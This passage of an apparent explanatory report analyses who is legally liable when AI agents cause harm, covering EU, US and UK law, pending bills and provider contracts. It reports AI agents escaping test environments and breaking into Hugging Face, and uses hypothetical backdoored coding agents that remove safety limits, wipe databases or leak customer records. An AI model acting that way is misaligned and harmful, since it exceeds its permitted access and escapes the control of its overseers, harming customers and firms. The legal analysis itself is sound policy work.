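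If the firm used the same model to sort job applications, the European Commission's *Article 25* would require it to have a written agreement with its model supplier. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the firm needs to meet its own duties. The article exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. In Version B, the firm might therefore have to negotiate with a developer who does not know it exists, or with the anonymous owner of an account on a hub.

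The 2026 amendment added a more specific duty for cases where someone turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one. The original provider must then tell the new provider about "known limitations and failure modes" and give it targeted access for testing. This is very close to what a deployer needs, but the original provider can avoid the duty by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The duty covers systems, such as a finished chatbot, but not a model on its own.

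Article 26 requires the deployer of a high-risk system to monitor it, stop using it if the deployer has reason to think it presents a serious risk, and report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities. The deployer must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months. None of these duties apply to an ordinary coding agent, so the act does not require the firm using one to keep the records an investigator would want.

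### What applies now, and what the EU postponed

The high-risk rules do not apply to anyone yet. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before most of the rules were due to start. They cited late technical standards and member states' slowness in setting up supervision. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline.

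This table follows the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The date for older models comes from the Commission's FAQ.

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties, including fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit |
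| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices |

The postponement also covers Articles 25 and 26, because artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* lists their sections under the later dates. The rules on written agreements and deployers' logs will therefore start in December 2027 at the earliest.

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, request access to a model to evaluate it, require providers to reduce a risk, and fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. It can also make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes private talks with providers as the preferred first step.

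These powers partly fill the gap exposed by the investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, where outsiders saw only what the companies agreed to show them, because the AI Office can require companies to disclose information. But *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect. The unit's task is systemic risk across the EU, so it is unlikely to investigate why one firm's agent wiped a database. Under Article 89, a firm that builds on a model can complain to the AI Office about the model's provider, but any fine goes to the public budget and the firm gets nothing.

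### Risk owners inside a provider

Providers can show that they meet their duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025. Most providers of the most advanced models have signed it. Its safety and security chapter requires them to assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks.

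Measure 8.1 of the Code requires a provider to divide responsibility for systemic risk into four parts and assign each to someone:

- **Risk oversight** is supervision of how the company assesses and reduces its risks, for example by a committee of the board.
- **Risk ownership** is managing the risks themselves and the response to serious incidents.
- **Risk support and monitoring** is helping the risk owners and checking their work.
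- **Risk assurance** is giving the board, or another independent body, a judgement on whether the whole process is adequate.

The provider must describe in its safety framework how it divides responsibilities. Measure 8.2 requires it to give the people who hold those responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power.

In October 2026, more than a year after the Code appeared, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret these measures. It concentrates on Measure 8.1 because that measure most needs clarification. The report analyses the measure's wording and purpose, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and turns the result into a checklist.

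Clear roles inside a provider help because a warning about a model is less likely to be overlooked if one person has to act on it. Weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, its staff saw signs of trouble but did not stop the test. A risk owner with the authority to stop it might have done so.

However, the Code does not settle which company owns a risk. In Version A, the provider might make its head of research the owner of the risk that a model contains a backdoor. That person can order more tests or a new training run but has no authority over the firm's logs or the passwords it gives its agent. The firm cannot instruct that person or claim its losses from them. In Version B, the fine-tuner may never have signed the Code and may have no board to report to.

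### Compensation for defective products

The AI Act obliges companies to prevent harm but does not itself provide compensation to people who suffer it. Some of them can claim compensation under the Product Liability Directive, which the European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopted as the *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024). It replaces a 1985 directive and imposes strict liability, so the victim does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, only that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

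Under the directive, software now counts as a product, whether it runs on the buyer's device or on a supplier's servers. The directive treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. It does not mention model weights, but they seem to be covered, because it defines a component as any item, "tangible or intangible", that is part of a product or connected to it. A model provider might argue that weights are only data, since the recitals exclude mere information, such as the content of an e-book. This argument looks weak, because weights do something when a computer runs them.

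The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the finished product. The victim can claim the full amount from either, and whoever pays can then try to recover some of it from the other. Neither can use a contract to limit what it owes the victim.

The victim also gets help with proof. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and can require documents that the defendant has to compile specially. The court must protect trade secrets and keep the request proportionate. It must presume that the product was defective if

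- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, which could include a rule in the Cyber Resilience Act; or
- the damage came from an obvious malfunction in normal use.

If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage. If technical complexity makes a defect or its causal role excessively difficult to prove, the victim only has to show that it is likely, and the court then presumes it. The recitals give machine learning as an example of such complexity, and the victim does not have to explain how the AI system works inside. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

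### First test: an injured customer

Suppose the firm sells a connected shower. The coding agent maintains the service on the firm's servers that controls the water temperature. On a certain date, a backdoor makes the agent remove the temperature limit, and the water scalds a customer.

The customer can sue the firm as the shower's manufacturer. An online service that a product needs to work counts as one of its components, and the directive's example is a service that regulates a smart fridge's temperature. Scalding water is probably an obvious malfunction, so the court would presume the defect. Burns are an expected result, so the court would presume the causal link too, and the customer can win without learning that the model had a backdoor.

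The firm has few defences. A third party's act, such as poisoning the training data, doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability to the victim. Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by proving that a defect probably arose after the sale, but not when the defect comes from software or a connected service within their control.

The firm's best hope is the development-risk defence. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific knowledge accessible at the time. The firm's own ignorance is not enough. A court would have to decide whether a hidden backdoor meets this standard. Microsoft's scanner found most of the backdoors in tests, but it needs the model's weights, and the directive does not settle whether a test is "accessible" if only the provider can run it. A court might also find that the relevant defect was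 the shower's lack of a separate, mechanical temperature limit, which anyone could have discovered.

The defence also varies by country, because member states may keep existing exceptions to it or create new ones for certain products. Under the 1985 directive, Finland and Luxembourg did not allow it.

In Version A, the customer could also sue the model provider. The customer would have to show that the model was defective and made the shower defective, which is why the backdoor matters here. Suing the provider would also let the court order it to disclose its test results, because the directive's disclosure rules cover defendants and leave evidence from outsiders to national law. The provider would probably reply that the fault lay in the shower's design, since the firm let an agent control hot water without a fixed limit. A component's maker is not liable if the component is defective only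 because of the finished product's design.

If the firm pays, it can try to recover the money from the provider under national law. It may then have to prove where the fault lay, which the customer did not need to do, and without the presumptions that helped the customer.

In Version B, the firm is even more likely to bear the cost alone. The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a product is liable for the software's defects. If the fine-tuner shared the model as a hobby, neither the customer nor the firm can use the directive to recover anything from the fine-tuner.

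The original developer may be in a different position. A product that a business supplies free of charge can still fall under the directive, and a large company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid services may be acting commercially. Courts will have to decide whether it is, and whether a model counts as open-source software when its developer publishes the weights but not the training data.

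A commercial fine-tuner is easier to hold liable under the directive than under the AI Act. Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it counts as its manufacturer. Whether a change is substantial depends mainly on whether it was unforeseen and created or increased a hazard, so the amount of computing power used is irrelevant. The fine-tuner can avoid liability by proving that the defect lies in a part it did not change. This is much harder to prove for a model than for a rebuilt washing machine, because fine-tuning can alter every weight.

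### Second test: a wiped database

If the same agent deletes the firm's order database and the firm loses €2 million in sales, the firm cannot claim under the directive, because only natural persons can. A self-employed person in the same position could not claim either, because the directive excludes property used exclusively for work, data used for work, and purely financial losses.

| Loss | Does the directive cover it? | Reason |
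|---|---|---|
| The shower scalds a customer | Yes | Personal injury |
| The agent deletes a customer's family photos | Yes, unless the customer can restore them for free | Destruction of private data |
| The agent leaks customers' records | No | A breach of privacy, which data-protection law covers |
| An agent loses a customer's savings | No | Purely financial loss |
| The agent deletes a freelancer's work files | No | Data used for work |
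| The agent wipes the firm's database | No | The firm is not a natural person |

The directive therefore does not cover the earlier example of a backdoored agent that copies customer records to an outside address. The customers could claim under the General Data Protection Regulation, usually against the firm, because it decided how to use their data.

This gap can also affect consumers. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the directive with JPMorgan's approach, which leaves losses from its AI agent with the customer. The directive will make a company that sells an agent under its own brand strictly liable if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses their money. Lost money is the most likely harm from agents that shop, trade or negotiate.

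Excluding businesses has a reasonable basis. Companies can negotiate contracts and buy insurance, while an injured consumer usually can't. Allowing claims for every lost sale could also make a provider liable for far more than it earned from the model. The first reason is weaker for a small firm that has to accept a large provider's standard terms.

### When the directive takes effect

The new rules apply to products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament. The 1985 directive continues to apply to products already on the market by then. In Version B, where the weights stay fixed, the old directive could apply for years. In Version A, a large update could count as a substantial modification, which would bring the updated model under the new rules.

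A directive works through national law, and member states have until 9 December to pass theirs. An injured customer generally cannot sue a company under the directive alone. In a country that misses the deadline, courts will have to keep applying the national law based on the 1985 directive, interpreting that law in line with the new directive as far as its wording allows. This could matter for agents because the 1985 directive did not mention software, and lawyers disputed for decades whether software was covered. EUR-Lex, the EU's database of law, lists the national measures that each government has reported.

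### The AI Liability Directive that the EU dropped

The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. It concerned claims based on fault, where the victim has to show that the defendant was careless or broke a legal duty. Both companies and individuals could have used it, and it would have applied to any loss that national law compensates, including financial loss.

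The proposal would have made such claims easier to prove. A court could have ordered the provider or user of a high-risk system to disclose evidence, and presumed a breach of duty if they refused. Once the victim had shown fault, the court could also have presumed that the fault caused the AI system's harmful output. For systems that were not high-risk, it could have presumed this only if the causal link was excessively difficult to prove.

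The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement between the Parliament and the member states. Industry groups had argued that the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive already covered the subject, and that a third law would add cost and uncertainty before anyone had seen how the other two worked. National courts can adapt national rules on fault, as they have for earlier technologies.

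Axel Voss, the German member of the European Parliament who led its work on the proposal, called the withdrawal a strategic mistake. Consumer organisations also objected, largely because the Product Liability Directive leaves out some losses. Someone who loses money to a faulty agent, or whom an AI system treats unfairly, has to rely on one of 27 national laws and prove what went wrong inside a system they cannot examine. Companies that sell across Europe also face 27 sets of rules.

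The critics are right about the gap, but the proposal would have filled little of it for the firm with the wiped database. Its coding agent is not normally high-risk, so the disclosure rule would not have applied. The presumption about causes might have applied, but only after the firm proved that the provider was at fault. The presumption would therefore help if the provider had seen the backdoor in its tests and said nothing, but not if it had tested carefully and still missed it, because then it would not be at fault. National law would also still decide whether the firm could claim lost sales, and German law, for example, rarely compensates purely financial loss without a contract.

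## Who is liable under American and British law?

Neither the United States nor Britain has a general statute on who pays when an AI system causes damage. Britain has a special rule for self-driving cars, under which the insurer pays the victim and then pursues whoever was at fault. For other AI systems, courts in both countries apply doctrines much older than software. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents define who pays for the damage a rogue agent causes, or how careful its developer has to be. All of the older doctrines are hard to apply to a backdoor that neither the model's provider nor the firm deploying it could reasonably have found.

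### Negligence

A company is liable in negligence if it fails to take reasonable care towards someone and this causes a foreseeable kind of harm. The victim has to prove the carelessness. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand wrote the test as an inequality. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of an accident and *L* the size of the loss. Few precautions remove a risk completely, so the useful comparison is between *B* and the amount by which the precaution lowers *P* × *L*.

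Suppose there is a 1% chance that a backdoor leaks the firm's customer records, and a leak would cost those customers $2 million. The expected loss is $20,000. A scan that catches one such backdoor in ten would save $2,000 on average, so the firm could reasonably skip it if it costs $10,000. Cutting the agent off from the customer database might cost $500 in staff time and would remove nearly all the risk. Unless the agent needs that access, the firm is careless to leave it. For a provider that serves 5,000 such firms, the same scan would save about $10 million, so a court should expect far more testing from the provider than from the firm.

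If the provider ran every worthwhile test and the firm granted only the access the job required, neither was negligent, so the customers bear the loss. Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* asks whether negligence is an adequate framework for such risks, which reasonable care cannot eliminate.

The firm whose agent wipes its order database has even less chance of winning a negligence claim, because courts in both countries rarely award damages for purely financial loss. In 2019, California's Supreme Court ruled that businesses could not recover damages for trade they lost during a huge gas leak near Los Angeles, because they had suffered no injury or property damage. English law makes an exception when one party has taken on responsibility for another's finances, for example by giving professional advice. A model provider that sells the same service to everyone has probably not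 done that. The firm could argue that lost data is damaged property, but American courts are divided on this, and the firm would still have to prove that the provider was careless.

### Product liability

American product liability law lets an injured person recover damages from any business that made or sold a defective product, often without proving that the business was careless. Courts recognise three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, and makers are liable for it no matter how careful they were. A design defect is a fault in the design itself, which the injured person usually proves by pointing to a safer alternative. A warning defect is a missing or inadequate warning.

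A planted backdoor departs from what the provider meant to build, so a victim could call it a manufacturing defect. If it is one, the provider would be liable even if no test could have found it. The provider would reply that a manufacturing defect normally affects only some units of a product, whereas every copy of these weights is the same. Latent misbehaviour that training itself produces, such as reward-seeking, looks more like a design defect because the provider's own grader rewarded it. The victim would then have to show that a safer way to train the model existed.

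For a product liability claim to succeed, a court also has to accept that a model is a product. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a chatbot and a teenager's suicide, in which a federal court in Florida allowed a product liability claim against the developer to proceed. The court also let the family pursue Google as the alleged maker of a component, a role close to the model provider's in Version A. The parties later agreed to settle, so the court did not decide whether the product was defective.

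Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers strictly liable for injuries and for damage to private property. It applies to "goods", and a judge in the Court of Appeal suggested in 1996 that a computer program counts as goods only when it comes on a disk. By that reasoning, neither a hosted model nor a downloaded one would count. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform in England and Wales, announced in 2025 that it would review product liability.

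The 1987 act has a development-risk defence like the EU's, but an English case about infected blood suggests that it might not protect the provider of a backdoored model. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions, in some cases before any test could detect the virus in donated blood. The High Court rejected the defence because the authority knew that some bags carried the virus, even though it could not tell which. Researchers have been publishing work on backdoors for years, so on the same reasoning a provider could not rely on the defence just because no test would have found the backdoor in its model. Later High Court judges have disagreed with parts of the judgment, which leaves the provider some room to argue.

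In 1970, the Illinois Supreme Court held that a hospital could be strictly liable for hepatitis in transfused blood even if no test could have detected it. But legislatures across the country protected blood suppliers from strict liability because patients needed the blood. Model providers could ask for similar protection, although it is harder to argue that coding agents are as necessary.

### Liability for an agent's acts

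In law, an agent is a person who acts on someone else's behalf. Under vicarious liability, an employer usually has to pay for a wrong that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer was not careless. This rule does not apply directly to an AI agent because it is not a legal person and cannot commit a wrong. Courts treat the AI agent as a tool and examine the actions of the people who built and used it.

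A court could extend the rule by analogy and hold the firm liable for what its coding agent does, just as a hotel is liable for a receptionist who carelessly hands out the master key. The victim would then not have to find the fault in the model. But employers are not liable when an employee pursues purposes of their own. In 2020, the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not liable for an employee who had leaked the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues out of spite. A firm could similarly argue that an agent with a backdoor was serving the attacker when it copied the customer records.

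The analogy might even support holding the provider liable. In a 1947 English case, *Mersey Docks*, a harbour authority hired out a crane with its driver, who carelessly injured someone. The firm that hired the crane told him what to move, but the authority was still liable because it kept control over how he operated the crane. In Version A, the firm tells the model what to do, while the provider controls how the model works and can change it at any time. In Version B, the firm runs the model itself and no other company has continuing control.

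### California's AB 316

California has a more specific law, AB 316, which became law on 13 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025). Since 1 January 2026, it has barred any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This covers the provider, the fine-tuner and the firm. FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* shows that they may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of anyone else.

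AB 316 stops a company from treating its agent as a separate wrongdoer, but neither the provider nor the firm would need that argument in the backdoor case. The law allows the provider to argue that a stranger poisoned the web pages and that no test would have caught it, and it allows the firm to argue that the fault came with the model.

The statute also does not divide blame among defendants, so older California rules apply. Under Proposition 51, which voters approved in 1986, a defendant at fault can owe all of the victim's economic losses, such as medical bills, but only its share of non-economic losses, such as pain.

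In the previous section's example, the coding agent controls the water temperature of a connected shower. Suppose a customer in Version B has $100,000 in medical bills, and a jury sets damages for pain at $300,000. The jury finds the firm 30% at fault, for relying on the agent to limit the temperature, and the anonymous fine-tuner 70%. The firm owes the full $100,000 for the bills and 30% of the damages for pain, or $90,000. The customer cannot collect the other $210,000 because the fine-tuner is anonymous. The customer would recover more under strict product liability, because California courts generally make the manufacturer of a defective product pay the full amount, here $400,000. Under English law, a victim can also claim the full amount from any one of the responsible parties, which then has to recover what it can from the others.

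### What British regulators expect

British regulators have rejected the same excuse. The competition, financial services, data protection and communications regulators work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which published a paper on agents in March 2026. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* reports the paper's message that "'my agent did it' is not a defence" any UK regulator will accept, and that an organisation has the same legal duties however autonomous its agent is. The DRCF's joint statement of 30 October, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), outlines how existing laws and regulations apply to personal AI agents, which act for individuals. The firm's coding agent is not a personal agent, but the March paper covers agents in general.

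In their March paper, the DRCF regulators describe a "many hands problem", in which responsibility is hard to divide because a model provider, a system provider and a deployer each contribute to the outcome. They give model providers a role in monitoring and emergency controls, and ask system providers to adapt those tools to the setting and deployers to oversee the agent in use. They also treat a model's opacity as a problem for the deployer, warning that organisations may break consumer, contract and data-protection law if they deploy agents whose decisions nobody can explain.

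If a backdoor leaked a firm's customer records in Britain, the data-protection regulator would probably begin with the firm. Under UK data-protection law, a company can avoid paying compensation by proving that it was not in any way responsible for the event. This would be very hard to prove for a firm that gave its agent more access than the job required. A firm that kept access to a minimum would have a reasonable case, and its customers might then have nobody to claim from.

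### California's suit against OpenAI

California's case over the July break-in at Hugging Face may give courts their first chance to decide how foreseeable an agent's misbehaviour is. The California Attorney General's Office filed the case in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law and creating a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares.

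The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment, deliberately left out the safeguards it puts in its public products, and ignored or missed earlier signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by describing its tests as strictly controlled, and that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

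OpenAI replied to California's lawsuit that the state "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). That reply may persuade people that the suit is unfair, but it is risky in court because OpenAI can hardly call a problem unforeseeable if every laboratory had already identified it. American courts have also held since the 1930s that a whole industry can be careless, so following common practice is not a complete defence to negligence.

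OpenAI both made the models and ran the agents, so the case will not show how to divide blame between a provider and a deployer. The state wants civil penalties, which go to the government, and an order that OpenAI change its practices, so the case will not compensate Hugging Face either. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments.

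A ruling for the state could also affect deployers. If a court finds it foreseeable that a capable agent might attack things it should leave alone, a firm that connects such an agent to its live servers will find it harder to claim that it didn't expect trouble. Other states may follow California. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports that more than a dozen attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident.

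### The White House prefers lawsuits to new rules

The Trump administration wants to use liability law to keep AI safe. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that nothing would secure safety better than making AI's creators "liable for what they build" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Former White House AI lead David Sacks also argues that existing liability law works better than new rules. On 9 October, the administration's new Super Intelligence Force warned developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, but did not specify what would happen if they failed to.

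Existing law does not clearly make the creators liable. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. A creator who took care is not liable for negligence, and courts have not settled whether product liability law applies to models. Members of Congress have therefore proposed three changes to liability law, which differ in who would bear the loss.

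### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act as Senate Bill 2937 on 29 September 2025, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. It would create a federal product liability claim and put the loss on the developer first. The Drug & Device Law Blog (2025) lists four grounds for suing a developer:

- careless design;
- a careless failure to warn;
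- breach of an express warranty, meaning a specific promise about the product;
- strict liability for a defective condition that is "unreasonably dangerous".

The list has no separate claim for manufacturing defects, the traditional claim that best fits a planted backdoor. A victim would have to rely on the last ground and persuade a court that the model was unreasonably dangerous. The bill would override state law only where the two conflict, so a victim could still have a state claim for a manufacturing defect. Leake & Andersson also report that the bill lets a court infer a defect without proof of a specific one, which would help someone who can show that an agent behaved dangerously but cannot examine its weights.

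A deployer would be liable if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary. It could also be held liable in the developer's place. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains that a deployer can ask the court to dismiss the claim if the developer is available and solvent, but stays in the case if the developer is missing or bankrupt.

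The bill would also bar a developer from using its contract with a deployer to waive the deployer's rights or unreasonably restrict the developer's own liability. This would matter most in Version A, where a small firm usually has to accept the provider's terms. But the committee's summary lists only the federal and state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals as possible plaintiffs, which leaves out a company that lost sales because its agent wiped a database.

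### The bills on agents

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. It would amend the federal hacking statute to add criminal and civil liability for operators and developers of AI agents. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) reports that an operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack.

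The test for developers is much easier to meet. Nearly every strong coding model can hack, and its developer knows this, so most cases would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable, which is a form of negligence test. A developer that had tested carefully for backdoors would have a good defence. The bill would probably also not cover most of the damage in the running example, because an agent that wipes its own firm's database with valid passwords has not broken into anything.

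Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act goes further. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers when agents cause harm, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. Of the three proposals, this one deals most clearly with a fault that nobody could have found, because the developer would bear the loss without any finding of carelessness or an unreasonably dangerous defect.

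None of these proposals is law. Hawley's office "announced" the agent bill, according to the release that Targeted News Service carried, and Trahan released the CLAIM Act as a draft. Any bill that the current Congress does not pass before it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Durbin did not run for re-election, so the AI LEAD Act would also need a new Democratic sponsor in the Senate. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley as at odds with the White House and much of the Republican Party over new AI regulation. Even so, the administration may accept a bill that extends liability more readily than one that creates a regulator.

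### When nobody can sue the publisher

The person who fine-tuned the model in Version B may be anonymous or have no money. This table shows who bears the scalded customer's loss in both versions, assuming the backdoor was in the model and no reasonable test would have found it.

| Rule | Who bears the loss in Version A | Who bears the loss in Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The customer, unless the firm should have added a temperature limit | The same |
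| American product liability | The firm, as maker of the shower; the provider too, if the model counts as a product | The firm; perhaps the original developer, if the fault began there |
| AI LEAD Act | The provider, if the model was unreasonably dangerous | The firm, standing in for the fine-tuner |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | The bill does not help, because the agent hacked nobody | The same |
| Trahan's draft | The provider | The fine-tuner in theory, but the customer if nobody else counts as the developer |

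Liability for developers works much better in Version A, where the provider is a known company with money. In Version B, the customer could not collect a judgment against an account name on a model hub. Even if the customer identified the fine-tuner, strict product liability normally applies only to businesses, so it would not cover a hobbyist who gave the model away. The customer could still sue the hobbyist for negligence but would have to prove carelessness.

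The original developer is easier to find. If its training introduced the backdoor, it is the natural defendant, but a customer who cannot identify the phrase or date that triggers the backdoor may be unable to prove where it came from. If the fine-tuner introduced it, the original developer has a strong defence, because the weights it released were clean. A hub could also be at fault if it ignored warnings about the model, but it is much harder to blame if it knew nothing, particularly when no practical test would have revealed the backdoor.

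The AI LEAD Act's stand-in rule solves the customer's problem by making the firm pay for a fault it could not find. This is harsh but less unfair than it seems, because the firm chose to build a product on a model from someone it could not sue. The rule would also give the firm a reason to choose a publisher that is identifiable and solvent, or to keep a mechanical temperature limit in the shower. However, careful hobbyists and small laboratories would lose users to large companies, even if their models were no more dangerous than the large companies' models.

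The rule would probably not help a firm that is itself the victim. If a backdoor in Version B wipes the firm's order database, the firm could sue the fine-tuner only under ordinary state law, and only if it could find them. In Version A, the firm could sue a solvent provider, but it would still face the rule against claims for purely financial loss, and its contract would usually decide the outcome.

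### Who should pay?

One view is that deployers should be liable for any agent they run. A customer knows which company sold the shower but may never have heard of the company that trained the model. The deployer also chose the agent's task, gave it access and profits from its work.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk, replies that this spares the party best placed to prevent harm. It argues for a model product liability law on the grounds that frontier developers have "exclusive control" over training data, testing and safety mechanisms, while deployers can do little to test or fix the model. It also objects that developers use contracts to shift liability onto deployers.

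The institute is right about testing in Version A. However, "exclusive control" is too strong because strangers can poison web pages and the deployer still controls what a faulty model can reach. In the Axios report, Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, argues that frontier laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that hosts and deployers should share it when their choices contribute to the harm. This approach works for a coding agent with needless access to customer records, but it helps less when the access was necessary and the laboratory was careful.

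Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, wants developers to be strictly liable, partly because an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Strict liability would also give developers a reason to take precautions that no court would think to require, such as funding research into better backdoor tests. Under negligence law, a developer has no legal reason to do more than a court would consider reasonable.

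Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubts that courts will take this step under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. American courts do impose strict liability for unusually dangerous activities such as blasting, but an agent that fixes code looks very different from those. The Future of Life Institute's model bill (2026) is narrower and would apply strict liability to the most powerful systems only when they cause catastrophic harm. This is easier to defend, but it would not help the scalded customer.

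The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan warns that liability can discourage developers from looking for hidden faults, because a developer that finds one creates evidence against itself. Ramakrishnan therefore argues for regulation that applies before any harm occurs.

A simple calculation shows when this worry is justified. Suppose a test costs $200,000 and finds half of all backdoors. There is a 1% chance that the model contains a backdoor that would cause $100 million in damage, and repairing it before release would cost $2 million. If the developer always pays for the damage, the test saves it

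0.01 × 0.5 × ($100 million − $2 million) = $490,000

on average, which is more than the test costs. If the developer pays only for faults it knew about, testing is a pure expense. Negligence law falls between these, because a court can also ask what the developer should have known. Where good tests are well established, skipping them is careless. Where they are new and unreliable, a developer can plausibly claim that it had no duty to run them.

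Strict liability removes the advantage of not knowing, so it answers much of Ramakrishnan's objection. But the answer assumes that victims can trace the damage to the model. If they manage this only 30% of the time, the developer expects to pay $30 million instead of $100 million, and the test saves it

0.01 × 0.5 × ($30 million − $2 million) = $140,000

which is less than the test costs. A developer that thinks only of its legal bill would skip the test, even under strict liability. Even OpenAI and Anthropic struggled to trace faults in their own agents, so the real rate could be low. A developer that could not pay $100 million would have a similarly weak incentive.

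This is a strong reason to require certain tests and records by law. But regulators would have to decide which tests to require, and no current test reliably finds backdoors. A fixed list could oblige developers to keep running tests that attackers have already learned to evade. Testing rules also do not compensate anyone, so they would have to supplement liability.

Others think existing law can adapt. Ryan Clarkson, whose firm benefits from suing AI companies, told Axios that consumer-protection and product liability law can address much of the problem. Calo expects negligence law to push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security. Lior points out that a court does not always need to understand an AI system to assign fault. If a self-driving car runs a red light, the court can infer fault from that alone.

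The inference of negligence is harder to draw when two companies controlled different parts of the system. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and could not know which of the doctors and nurses had caused it. The California Supreme Court let the case go ahead against all of them, which put pressure on each to explain what had happened. After an agent scalds a customer, a court could similarly let a case proceed against both the provider and the firm. That would at least bring the provider's test results and the firm's logs before the same court. But if both companies could show that they took every reasonable precaution, the customer would still lose a negligence claim.

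## Can contracts and insurance settle who bears the loss?

If a hidden fault makes the coding agent wipe the firm's order database, the firm will probably recover nothing under product liability or negligence law. It can still try to claim under its contract with the model provider or its own insurance, but standard contracts leave most of the loss with the firm, and some insurers have started to exclude losses caused by AI.

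### What model providers promise

Suppose the firm in Version A, which uses a closed model on the provider's machines, pays $20,000 a year for the model and loses $1 million when the agent wipes the database. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as published in November 2026, the firm gets the model "as is". Anthropic warrants little more than its authority to sign the agreement. It excludes liability for lost profits, revenue and data, which would probably make up most of the $1 million. For anything else, it caps its liability at the fees the firm paid in the previous 12 months, here $20,000. The exclusion and the cap apply even if Anthropic was negligent or would otherwise be strictly liable.

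OpenAI promised slightly more in the May 2025 version of its services agreement, which warranted that the service would match its documentation in all material respects. But a model with a backdoor can do everything its documentation describes, and OpenAI did not guarantee "that defects will be corrected". OpenAI replaced this version in January 2026, and ConductAtlas, an archive of online terms, reports that the new one also caps liability at 12 months' fees.

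In Version B, the firm downloaded a fine-tuned open-weight model and has only a licence. A common one is Apache 2.0, which OpenAI chose for its open-weight gpt-oss models. Under this licence, the publisher promises nothing about quality and pays for losses only if the law requires it, for example after a deliberate or grossly negligent act.

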